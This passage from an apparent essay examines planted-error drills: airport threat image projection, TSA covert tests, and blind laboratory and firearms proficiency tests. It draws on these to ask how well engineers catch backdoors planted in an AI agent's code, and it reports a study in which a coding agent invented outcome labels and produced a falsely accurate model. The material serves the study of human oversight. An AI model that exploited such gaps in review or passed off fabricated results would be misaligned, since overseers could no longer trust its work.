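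Most of the courses were also one-time events. A driver might go years between a skid lesson and a skid, and could lose the skill in that time but stay confident. An organisation that plants errors every month gives its reviewers regular practice, and can lower their confidence when it shows them what they missed. On the other hand, messages telling reviewers that they caught a planted error could raise their confidence, and the drivers and observers never got such messages. None of these studies compared people who had passed a test with people who had failed one, so the effect of passing could be larger or smaller than the effects they measured.

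Overconfidence would also have different consequences for drivers and for engineers who review an AI agent's code. The International Road Federation stresses that driving is largely self-paced, because drivers choose their speed and whether to drive at all, so those who overrate themselves can make the task harder. Engineers can read an agent's changes faster, but they don't usually choose how many they receive, because their managers decide how much code the agent may submit.

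## Fictional weapons and covert tests at airport checkpoints

Airport screeners face staged threats for as long as they do the job. Software puts fictional weapons into the X-ray images they read, and testers try to carry prohibited items past them. Some airports use both kinds of drill on the same screeners, so researchers can check whether success in one predicts success in the other.

### How threat image projection works

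Threat image projection (TIP) tests airport screeners during their ordinary work. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the system at a European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The software sometimes inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife at a random position in the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the object was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. The system records each fictional weapon as a hit or a miss under the screener's name.

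Airports usually add fictional weapons to the images of 1% to 4% of bags, and the airport in the study aimed for 2.9%. Each screener there saw an average of 345 fictional weapons every six months, or about three per working day. The system notified screeners of both their hits and their misses.

TIP is meant to give screeners more weapons to find, because real bombs and guns are extremely rare in daily work, and to measure how many they catch. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their results.

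The system at this airport could not measure false alarms properly. It counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags did contain a forbidden bottle of liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. A high score may therefore reflect a readiness to reject bags rather than skill at recognising weapons.

### Why rare weapons are easy to miss

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. In simple laboratory tasks where one image in a hundred contains a target, people find only about 70% of the targets, according to *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, a literature review and survey. Some of these misses may come from a sensible rise in the criterion, like Ana's in the earlier example.

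Newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), so learning what weapons look like does not remove the effect. Stricter instructions don't seem to help either. Lau and Huang (2010) concluded that the effect depends on people's past experience of how common targets are, not on what they expect in future, and that planting extra targets is the only effective remedy. As in the Berlin experiments, experience seems to influence people more than a warning does.

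The tendency to miss rare targets has limits. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people rarely missed them when they could correct their answers, so some misses may be hasty responses rather than failures to see. In radiology, low prevalence seems to increase misses only below about 1%, though the evidence is sparse. If the same is true of baggage, a TIP rate of 2.9% might be enough to avoid the problem.

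The best test of this idea would compare how many real weapons screeners catch with TIP switched on and switched off. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for screening at nearly 440 American airports, could have run this comparison. Between 2009 and 2012 it installed new X-ray machines that were incompatible with its TIP software, and TIP stayed off at some airports for long periods. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, mentions these periods only as a cause of missing data.

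### Fictional weapons that look fictional

The software places weapons at random, so some images look odd. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an angle in a tray where everything else is straight. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of real TIP images. About 34% had a visual flaw or showed an unlikely scene. The share was 8% for weapons in bags and 65% for weapons among loose items in a tray.

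If screeners learn to spot these flaws, their scores will be a poor measure of how well they detect real weapons. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) examines how much the flaws matter. In the study, 83 professional screeners did a simulated task built around 600 TIP images from a large European airport. Each image appeared both with and without its weapon.

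Screeners found weapons that lay at an odd angle about 6.5 percentage points more often. They were no better at finding weapons that seemed to pass through other objects, perhaps because a screener has to notice a bomb before noticing that it is inside a shoe heel. About one image in six showed a weapon at an odd angle, so the researchers estimate that fixing the alignment would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

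The choice of bag mattered far more. The detection rate was about ten points lower when the researchers left out bags with little in them. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so a score based on all bags overstates how often screeners would catch a real attack. A security team that plants backdoors to test reviewers might likewise focus on making the code look authentic and give too little thought to whether it is in a twenty-line change or a two-thousand-line one.

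The simulated task had its own weaknesses, since screeners knew it was a study and a quarter of the images contained a weapon, compared with a few per cent at the airport. The estimates also come from a statistical model of existing images, so other differences between the images could explain part of the effects.

### How many images a fair score needs

Some TIP images are much harder than others, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. Buser and colleagues measured how much, using almost 1.2 million TIP results from 728 screeners over four years. They randomly split each screener's results into two halves and checked how closely the two scores agreed across screeners.

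They express the answer as a reliability between 0 and 1. At 0.7, 70% of the variation between screeners' scores comes from real differences and 30% from chance. They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for an individual. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, shows how reliability grows with the length of a test:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

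Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. In the first six months of the study, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7. A test 1.71 times as long, with 159 images, would reach 0.8. A reliability of 0.9 would take 357 images.

The number of images needed to measure screeners reliably roughly doubled over the four years. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of the screeners had not seen that many. This was probably because average scores had risen so far that screeners differed little. Scores may have risen because screeners got better at finding weapons or because they came to recognize the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of each weapon, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributed.

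Averaged over the whole study, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 214 images. If code review were similar, a company that showed each engineer one planted flaw per working day would need about ten months of drills to rank them fairly. Most proposals for testing reviewers would produce far fewer results per person.

### Fictional weapons compared with smuggled ones

The same airport regularly ran covert tests, in which people it had recruited tried to take prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these tests with the TIP scores of the screeners who read the X-ray images. In each of these 1,184 tests, the item was in a bag.

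Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching the smuggled item. Earlier, Mitroff and colleagues (2017) had found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert-test results in one dataset but none in another. The newer, larger study makes it fairly clear that TIP measures some real ability to detect threats.

But the screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, while their average TIP score was close to 90% by the middle of the study. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on TIP to catch 90% of real threats.

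Screeners' odds of catching an item in a covert test were 88% lower in the hardest category than in the easiest. A screener who catches 90% of the easiest items would catch only about 52% of the hardest. However, the airport's quality team reviewed the difficulty ratings after each test, when it already knew the result, and may have been inclined to rate a missed item as hard.

The 79% may also be too high, because the airport organised the tests itself and American experience suggests that screeners often recognise such tests. If that happened here, the true gap between TIP scores and real detection is wider than about ten points.

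### When the system replies that nothing was planted

Buser and colleagues also pass on a warning about the feedback. Screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe when the system indicates that it inserted nothing, even though that message should logically make them more worried.

Suppose a million bags go through a checkpoint. The software adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray images of 29,000 of them, another 1,000 contain something harmless that looks just as alarming, and one contains a bomb. When a screener sees an alarming shape, the chance that it is the bomb is 1 in 30,001. If the system then indicates that it inserted nothing, the chance rises to 1 in 1,001, about thirty times as high. But a screener who has seen thousands of weapons, all of them fictional, may feel relieved by that message.

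The study did not measure how often screeners make this mistake, but a drill could plausibly create false confidence this way, even in screeners whose confidence in their own eyesight is accurate. An engineer could make the same error if a review tool announced after every rejection whether the security team had planted the flaw. Covert tests partly remedy this, because the smuggled weapon is still in the bag after the system has ruled out a fictional one. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason.

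### American pass rates that were too high

TSA began a covert-testing programme called the Aviation Screening Assessment Program in 2007. Local role players took prohibited items through checkpoints in about 6,500 tests a year. Screeners who failed a test had to stop doing that task until they completed remedial training.

In fiscal year 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat the same kind of test at 40 airports. Screeners did worse against the contractor's testers than against local testers, and TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably overstated performance. They were already suspicious because some airports had reported much higher detection rates than others on identical tests.

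The most likely explanation is that screeners recognised the testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding role players the screeners didn't know. One smaller airport relied on new recruits, the National Guard and staff from other federal agencies.

TSA replaced the programme in 2016. Local teams still ran most of the tests, but headquarters teams now repeated some of them as a check. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the two sets of results, using about 15,600 tests from fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018. In all three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught a smaller share of the items carried by headquarters testers than of those carried by local testers. The gap was larger than TSA's limit for trustworthy data, although it generally narrowed towards the end. The government keeps the detection rates secret, so the public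 cannot know how much too high the local figures were.

GAO staff also watched 22 of these tests. Screeners passed every local test that GAO staff saw but failed many of those run by headquarters. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, as he usually did. At another, a screener said staff often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag.

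Screeners recognizing local testers may not explain the whole gap between local and headquarters results. About 80 local teams built their own test bags, partly from items they bought themselves, and some of these bags may have been easier than the headquarters versions. But the two sets of results agreed well for checked baggage, as one would expect if recognition explained much of the gap, because screeners there never see the person who brought the bag.

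A separate TSA office, Inspection, did more to keep its tests secret. Its testers told the airport's security director only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word spreads quickly. They also had to wait before returning to the same airport. The office discarded results from any officer who had already faced the same item in a test.

Secrecy also could not fix the local tests' poor coverage of a known risk. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 listed 20 ways to attack through the lanes where pre-approved passengers get lighter screening, but only one of the 30 scenarios that local and headquarters teams used the following year involved those lanes. Managers had chosen the scenarios mainly by professional judgment. In *Aviation Security*, GAO's testimony to Congress, Johnson (2019) said that TSA had since begun to base the choice on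 its risk assessments.

### The Inspector General's tests

The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, runs independent tests. In April and May 2015, auditors with no special training went through checkpoints at eight airports with disabled handguns and imitation explosives hidden on their bodies. John Roth, then Inspector General, told Congress that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and similar at every airport (Roth 2015, in *TSA*, public version of his testimony). He added that they were not unexpected, since covert tests in 2011, 2012 and 2014 had also found serious weaknesses.

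The unclassified summary of DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reports that a second round of checkpoint tests in 2017 again found problems with screeners' performance and with equipment. The failure rate is secret. When ABC News asked an unnamed source whether it was 80%, the source said this was "in the ballpark", as quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*. The source also said that the testers included secretaries and not security experts.

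A failure rate near 80% could be consistent with the 79% success rate at the European airport because the two tests measured different things. The European figure is for screeners reading X-ray images of bags, while the Inspector General tested the whole checkpoint. Roth blamed the 2015 failures on technology and procedures as well as human error. Even a screener who reads X-ray images very well cannot catch a gun that a body scanner misses. A TIP score is therefore a narrow measure, covering only one of the ways to get a weapon onto an aircraft.

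### Useful for alertness, poor for planning training

GAO had recommended that TSA analyse its TIP results nationally to identify training needs. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA studied several months of data and reported in July 2017 that TIP was effective at keeping screeners vigilant but a poor basis for designing training, because the software inserts images at random. TSA decided to rely instead on threat intelligence, covert tests and focused practice sessions with X-ray images.

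A low threat image projection (TIP) score shows that a screener missed many fictional weapons, but because the images are placed at random, it doesn't show why. The screener may not recognise a certain kind of bomb, may struggle with cluttered bags or may have had a run of hard images. Enough data could separate some of these causes, as the European research did by rating each image, but that takes a lot of work.

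Covert tests didn't reveal much more about why screeners failed. After each failure, testers had to decide whether the screener lacked knowledge, lacked skill or gave the procedure too little importance. GAO found that testers chose one of the three far more often than the others, and some admitted they picked it by default after ruling out the other two.

Finding a weakness also did not ensure that anyone fixed it. The Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses to a process TSA set up in 2015 to deal with such weaknesses. In June 2019, eight were still unresolved after 13 to 39 months.

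### Whose confidence was too high

TSA used the local pass rates to report its performance to the White House's Office of Management and Budget every quarter. It continued to do so after the contractor's tests cast doubt on local testing, and even after headquarters teams began to find lower detection rates. It did not tell the budget office until October 2018 that it was reviewing the quality of the figures and planned to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

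This is the clearest case so far of a staged drill inflating an organisation's official account of how well it detects threats. It is weaker evidence about what TSA's managers privately believed, since some had doubted the figures for years and TSA itself paid for the tests that exposed the problem. The drills were most likely to mislead people who saw only the quarterly percentage. Roth thought the underlying problem was a culture that "resisted oversight", but his tests did not measure that.

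Managers also had some reason to want accurate figures by then. From fiscal year 2018, TSA judged its airport and regional directors partly on how closely local test results matched those from headquarters' tests. An airport that made its own tests easy to recognise would do badly on that measure even if its screeners passed every one.

None of this shows how confident the screeners were. A screener who catches a gun because they recognise the bag knows why they passed, and need not think more highly of their skill. A manager who sees only the pass rate doesn't know how the gun was caught, so drills could make an organisation overconfident even if its screeners are not.

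McCarley and Gosney (2005) studied how people judged their own performance in a simulated luggage-screening task. But the large studies of TIP and the audits of covert testing recorded only what screeners caught. TSA surveyed trainees after a few important courses, asking among other things how confident they were that they could apply what they had learned. It aimed for 90% of them to agree or strongly agree with the survey's statements. At the time of GAO's 2016 report, TSA did not check whether any of its courses improved results at the checkpoint, so it set a target for confidence without knowing how much was justified.

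### Fictional patients for radiologists

Radiologists also spend much of their time looking for things they seldom find, and hospitals usually discover what a radiologist missed only later, if at all. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* proposes a version of TIP for them. A hospital would insert scans of fictional patients into a radiologist's normal work, record whether the radiologist found the abnormality and give feedback.

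The researchers emailed a survey about the idea to all 1,503 members of the Association of University Radiologists, and 153 responded. Of these, 31% agreed that hospitals should use fictional patients to monitor radiologists in real time, 44% disagreed and 25% were neutral. Because only 10% of members responded, people with strong opinions may be overrepresented, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

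The most common objection was time away from clinical work, which worried 89% of respondents, while 84% foresaw confusion when a radiologist tried to report an urgent finding about a patient who didn't exist. Many also feared legal liability (72%) or disciplinary action (67%). Some 58% thought radiologists would feel upset or patronised, and 63% thought they would be distracted by constantly wondering what was real. That last worry resembles the one about TIP feedback, since a radiologist who suspects that a striking tumour is fictional may respond to it with less urgency.

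The respondents were more open to feedback than to punishment. More than half wanted to hear their result immediately, and 76% thought a simple acknowledgement on the spot was the best response to a miss. Almost all said the radiologist should see the results, but only 57% would show them to a radiology supervisor.

Among them, 87% wanted cases of typical difficulty and 75% wanted easy ones, but only 53% wanted hard ones. A drill built to those preferences would probably produce high scores that were a poor measure of how well radiologists find the cancers they are most likely to miss. However, 71% were willing to include cases that the same radiologist had missed before. Those would be among the most useful for correcting overconfidence, because they are the radiologist's own errors rather than scans that someone else considers difficult.

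## Open and blind tests in forensic and drug-testing laboratories

At American airports, auditors could only infer how much staff had raised their scores by recognising the tests. Laboratories allow a cleaner comparison, because an organiser can label one sample as a test and disguise another as a real sample from a patient or suspect.

In 1981, Joe Boone and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) tested 13 laboratories that analysed urine for 262 methadone clinics, which give heroin addicts a substitute drug and must check that patients take it and stay off heroin. Hansen, Caudill and Boone published the results in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soaring Demand Erodes Drug-Test Labs’ Efficiency* (1986), the laboratories got an average of 98% right on open samples, which they knew were tests, with individual scores from 76% to 100%. On disguised samples, the average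 was 69%, with scores from 11% to 100%.

If the 98% is a simple average over laboratories, the twelve that scored above 76% must have been almost perfect. Scores on the open test therefore barely distinguished them, although some were doing very poor routine work. Only six of the 13 detected methadone acceptably in the blind test, and only one or two did so for drugs such as cocaine and morphine.

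Peter Bensinger, a consultant and former head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, objected that laboratories had since become more careful and more likely to confirm positive results with a second test. Boone agreed that they had improved but expected blind results to remain worse than open ones. A later pilot study of 50 commercial laboratories, *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988), gives him some support. The researchers found more apparent missed drugs in the blind tests, though they had serious difficulty running those tests and comparing them with the open ones.

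### Why open tests flatter laboratories

Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, made a fairer comparison by sending laboratories portions of the same blood samples in both open and blind tests. The study used up to 72 batches of blood and as many as 42 certified laboratories. Results fell outside the acceptable range 4.5% of the time in the open test and 17.7% in the blind one. In the first phase, seven of 22 laboratories passed the open test but scored below the 80% pass mark on the blind one.

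Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories made a special effort on open samples, but that most of the differences between open and blind results were too small to matter to patients. Only two of the seven had gross discrepancies. Open and blind results do differ, but the gap can be much smaller than the CDC figures indicate.

Laboratories can make a special effort on test samples in several ways. Emil deVera of California's health department told the Los Angeles Times that a laboratory with a "hotshot chemist" would give that person the test samples. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a routine sample once but measure a test sample several times and report the average. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop other work to concentrate on the test.

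Averaging alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the lead study. Suppose measurement errors are random and follow a bell curve. If 17.7% of single readings miss the acceptable range, its limits must lie 1.35 standard deviations from the true value. Averaging two readings divides the standard deviation by √2, which puts the limits further out:

1.35 × √2 ≈ 1.91 standard deviations

Only about 5.6% of the averages would then miss, close to the 4.5% in the open test. The improvement in this example comes from taking one more reading than a patient's sample would get, not from greater skill. Similarly, an engineer in an announced drill might run a suspicious change twice.

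These studies measured laboratories' accuracy but not their staff's confidence. They show how much staff would have overestimated the accuracy of routine work if they had judged it by scores on open tests, but not whether staff judged it that way.

### How Houston disguises its tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center took over the city's police crime laboratory in 2014 and began blind testing in September 2015. Its quality director, Lori Wilson, said in the announcement that people tend to be "hypersensitive" during a test even when the policy is to treat it as routine (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

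*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how members of the Quality Division, who take no part in the analysis, create a blind test case. They invent a suspect with a fake-name generator, pick a Houston address from an online map and obtain a case number from the police records system. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label and seal the vials in the kit the police use.

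The evidence then goes to the police property room, where staff give it a barcode. For most kinds of evidence, the Quality Division submits a request for analysis under the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. It also tells the officer about the fake case, since an analyst may phone with a question. By 2018 the target was for blind cases to equal 5% of each section's casework, which meant 30 drug cases and one firearms case a month.

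Blind tests cannot fully imitate real casework. The Quality Division must keep invented suspects out of state and national databases, so fake fingerprint cases can only involve minor crimes, for which examiners search prints locally, and fake DNA cases stop before the national database search.

### Analysts who spot a test

Analysts completed 901 blind cases by the end of 2018 and recognised 51 of them as tests. Forty of the 901 were exercises in which a second firearms examiner knowingly worked without seeing the first examiner's conclusions. Excluding those 40, analysts recognised 5.9% of the cases. The rate was 11% for seized drugs and under 1% for fingerprint comparison.

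Examiners could identify tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so Quality Division staff began writing with their non-dominant hands. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly called it a test, although she had never examined that gun. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody using it would have held it.

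Analysts who report a suspected test must explain their reasons. They get a Starbucks gift card if they are right and pay $1 if they are wrong. This is meant to reveal flaws in the disguise, since a test that an analyst recognises but does not report would spoil the results. But Hundl and colleagues count only the correct reports, so the share of suspicions that were right is unknown.

The payments encourage guessing. If the card were worth $10, an analyst would gain on average by reporting any case with more than a one in eleven chance of being a test. About one case in twenty is a test, so a clue only twice as common in tests as in real cases would justify a guess. Hundl and colleagues say that the reward made analysts "hyperaware" of the programme, so some may also treat odd-looking real cases differently.

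### What a perfect record leaves open

The laboratory rated all 901 cases satisfactory. Some results differed from what the Quality Division expected, but Hundl and colleagues attribute these to mistakes in preparing the samples. In one case, the Quality Division had contaminated a sample of supposedly pure cocaine with methamphetamine, which the analyst reported. An organiser who assumed the answer key was right would have blamed the analyst.

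Two of the satisfactory cases still exposed faults. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work, and the drug analysis made that work impossible. The laboratory added a third check. An open test posted directly to the analyst would not have exposed this fault, because it would not have included the box.

The blood-alcohol section has the strongest record. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reports 317 blind cases. All 89 alcohol-free samples tested negative, and the other 228 averaged 0.4% to 6.3% below their target concentrations, within the laboratory's stated uncertainty of about 9%. But by the calculation used earlier for twenty straight catches, 89 correct negatives are compatible with a false-positive rate of about 3%.

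Pass rates also depend on what counts as correct. Samples made to contain 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for drivers in Texas, came back at between 0.073 and 0.078. The laboratory counts these results as correct because they are close enough to 0.08. If they were graded only on whether they showed the limit had been reached, all of them would be wrong.

### No errors and many inconclusive answers

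Firearms examiners compare marks on fired bullets and cartridge cases under a microscope to judge whether the items came from the same gun, and can answer yes (an identification), no (an elimination) or inconclusive. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report in *Blind testing in firearms* that Houston's 11 examiners completed 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021, making 570 determinations. No examiner matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun.

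Neuman and colleagues left out 12 comparisons because they could no longer establish the right answer. Of the remaining 558 determinations, 225 (40.3%) were inconclusive although a definite answer existed. The 558 include 29 items, such as fragments, that the examiners correctly set aside as unfit for comparison. Without those items, 42.5% were inconclusive.

| Evidence | Truth | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
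|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases | Same gun | 194 | 184 | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| Cartridge cases | Different guns | 71 | 24 | 47 (66%) | 0 |
| Bullets | Same gun | 192 | 83 | 109 (57%) | 0 |
| Bullets | Different guns | 72 | 13 | 59 (82%) | 0 |

The examiners' lack of errors means little unless we know how often they gave a definite answer, because an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would also have made none. They nearly always gave a definite and correct answer for cartridge cases from the same gun, but they gave a definite answer in only 37 of 143 comparisons of items from different guns. They ruled out a match between bullets 13 times, always because of a difference in the type of gun, such as its calibre, and never when the bullets came from two guns of the same type.

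That matters to an innocent suspect whose gun the police have seized, because the examiners in these tests usually failed to clear such a person, although they did not wrongly implicate one. They answered "inconclusive" for 74% of pairs from different guns and 31% of pairs from the same gun, so the answer was 2.4 times as likely when the guns differed. A jury would be wrong to take it as a hint that the guns were the same, since in these tests it was evidence that they were different.

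Neuman and colleagues defend the inconclusive answers on the grounds that some bullets carry too little information for anyone to decide, and that forcing a choice might turn honest doubt into errors. The laboratory also made many cases hard on purpose, for example by using Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly, so the 40.3% is not an estimate of the rate in real casework. This defence is fair, but someone has to judge which inconclusive answers were justified, and in Houston the firearms section's own managers do this.

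Both Houston papers say that the programme gives staff more confidence when they testify in court. The blood-alcohol results largely justify that confidence. The firearms results justify confidence in the identifications that examiners make, but the evidence is weaker than 570 independent determinations would provide, because many comparisons reused the same bullets and two examiners agreed on each answer. The firearms results give little support to an examiner's claim to be good at recognising when two guns differ.

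### An open test that went badly

Firearms examiners elsewhere mostly take open tests from commercial suppliers, with error rates of 1% or less. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) report that the president of Collaborative Testing Services, a large supplier, has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. They add that examiners boast of flawless records and that courts hear the low error rates as evidence of expertise. If so, easy tests have inflated confidence among courts as well as examiners, though nobody has measured by how much.

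In 2023 the same company sent out a test in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the known gun. One was an easy elimination. For the other three, examiners gave 161 false identifications, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusive answers. The error rate depends on what one does with the last group:

- Counting inconclusive answers as acceptable, as the company did: 161 ÷ 840 = 19%
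- Leaving them out: 161 ÷ 433 = 37%
- Counting them as errors: 568 ÷ 840 = 68%

Scurich and Albright give a slightly lower figure, up to 35%, for the second method. They argue that test designers must specify and justify their scoring rule, and they would prefer that examiners rate their confidence in every comparison. Researchers could then calculate how well each examiner separates matching from non-matching pairs without deciding what "inconclusive" means. They could also check whether the examiners' confidence was justified.

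This open test produced many false identifications, while Houston's blind tests produced none, the reverse of the pattern in drug testing. The bullets and the examiners differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of blind testing. But some examiners said they assumed a test must contain a match, and one wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers. Knowing they are being tested can lead people to guess what the organiser wants, as well as making them careful.

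### Overseers who can escalate

Many engineers who review an AI agent's code also have a third option, passing a change to a senior colleague. Suppose an engineer faces 20 planted backdoors, rejects six and escalates the other 14. The security team can truthfully report that the engineer approved none of them. But if the senior colleague would stop only half of the escalated changes, the two of them would catch 13 of the 20, or 65%.

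Escalation can also overload the senior colleague who receives the escalated changes. If the engineer escalates 70% of faulty changes and 30% of sound ones, then out of 10,000 ordinary changes with ten faults, the colleague will receive about 3,000, of which seven are faulty, or one in every 430. A drill with 20 backdoors in a short queue doesn't show how well anyone would find faults that rare.

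A second examiner's check is less useful if they can see the first examiner's conclusion. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. Houston's figures show a similar pattern. The two examiners initially disagreed in eight of its 40 blind verifications. By contrast, Neuman and colleagues found one documented consultation over differing conclusions in the 51 blind cases, where the second examiner could normally see the first one's answer. The European researchers did not know the right answers, so the extra disagreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. Even so, an engineer who escalates a change with the note "probably fine" may get approval with little independent review.

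### The cost of blind tests and the case for open ones

In 2018, Houston's blind programme spent about $29,000 on blood-alcohol samples and related supplies, but only about $1,100 on other materials, because the police supplied drugs and guns that they were about to destroy. Open tests for the same sections cost about $28,000. Labour is the larger expense. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff, and it also depends on police officers willing to lend their names.

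Organisations may find it hard to keep paying for tests that everyone passes. American transport employers once had to send drug-testing laboratories blind samples from fictitious donors. The Department of Transportation (2017) ended that requirement from January 2018 because, according to the National Law Review, blind samples had revealed no false positives in 25 years.

That is a good reason to worry less about false accusations, but not about missed drugs, where Davis and colleagues saw blind results get worse. Blind samples may also have discouraged laboratories from taking more care with open test samples than with real ones. Parsons and colleagues suggest that occasional blind tests could have this effect. Blind samples were never the only safeguard, since the Department of Health and Human Services also required inspections twice a year and quarterly proficiency tests.

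Open tests are easier to run, and every laboratory can receive similar samples, so their results can be compared. They are also better for finding out why something went wrong. Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, warned that good results on tests sent by mail did not guarantee good routine work. But they found that open follow-up tests, with a visit or a telephone call, were very effective at tracing the source of errors. In an open test, an inspector can stand beside a chemist and watch each step, whereas in a blind test the inspector's presence would reveal that it was a test.

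Houston therefore uses both open and blind tests, and the gap between the scores can help a manager decide what to fix. If a laboratory scores 98% on open tests and 69% on blind ones, its chemists probably know how to do the analysis and would gain little from a course, whereas chemists at a laboratory that scores 69% on both may well need one.

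## Planted errors in AI output checked by people

Experiments in which people check AI output for errors the researchers already know about are recent and mostly small. In some, the researchers plant the errors, as a security team does in a drill. Others use mistakes an AI made by itself on questions with known answers, so the errors are realistic. A few also asked people how confident they were.

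### Eight defects in a data analysis

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each had half an hour to review, without AI help, a plan for analysing how employees use Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a notebook of code and results from such an analysis. The researchers presented both documents as an AI agent's work and asked whether they were good. They told participants to improve the plan by editing it, and to write a critique of the notebook with suggestions for the next version. The documents contained eight planted defects, five in both and three in the notebook alone.

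| Planted defect | People (of 20) who caught it in either document | People who caught it in the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out employees who never used Copilot | 14 | 5 |
| Uses only one measure of adoption | 12 | 8 |
| Groups employees only by department | 12 | 9 |
| Treats an arbitrary correlation cut-off as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
| Shows correlations to managers as a bar chart | 8 | 4 |
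| Chart axis makes tiny differences look large | 3 | 3 |
| Code does not do what the text claims | 0 | 0 |
| Write-up never states that the result was near zero | 0 | 0 |

On average, participants caught fewer than three of the eight defects. A careful reader could find the first five in the text, but the last three required checking a claim against the code or the data. In the notebook, participants caught defects that were visible in the text 28% of the time and those that required checking 5% of the time, so their scores depended heavily on the mix of defects.

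These detection rates are low, but they may understate what people noticed, because a catch counted only if the participant wrote it down. Some participants may have seen a poor chart and thought it too minor to mention. Ma and colleagues did not report how many sound features people criticised, so nobody can calculate d' from the results.

### A flaw in the participants' own work

Before the review, the same people had spent half an hour using a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and the written instructions said so. Without intervention, the agent invented a rule that labeled employees as having left based on working habits such as long hours, then built a model to predict those labels from the same habits. The model appeared about 90% accurate or better because it was mostly reproducing the agent's rule.

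Fifteen participants got as far as producing a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of those 11 participants noticed it, although four of them were among the more experienced in data science. Ma and colleagues had chosen a task on which they knew the agent tended to make this error, which is a useful alternative to planting errors by hand.

Participants then rated how confident they were that their output was high quality. Those who had trusted AI more at the start were much more confident (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was not measurably better. With 20 people, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and quality. Participants also rated their confidence in their output rather than in their ability to find faults, so the ratings are indirect evidence of overconfidence in checking.

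Some people did recognize that they couldn't judge the agent's work. One designer, who gave the lowest possible confidence rating, said while reading it, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

The researchers also asked participants, before and after the session, how much human involvement AI agents need in their usual work. Seven of the 12 less experienced participants were less involved than their first answer implied, and none was more involved. Only four of the 20 participants changed their answer afterwards. Participants may have been right about their usual work, which the task did not closely resemble, but the session provided no evidence that people revise such beliefs without feedback.

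### When AI help lowers detection

Reviewers increasingly have AI tools to help them check AI work. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI had lied or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and others tested factual knowledge or reasoning. The researchers picked tasks that AI models often got wrong, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got about 35% of the questions wrong. Three raters voted on each question.

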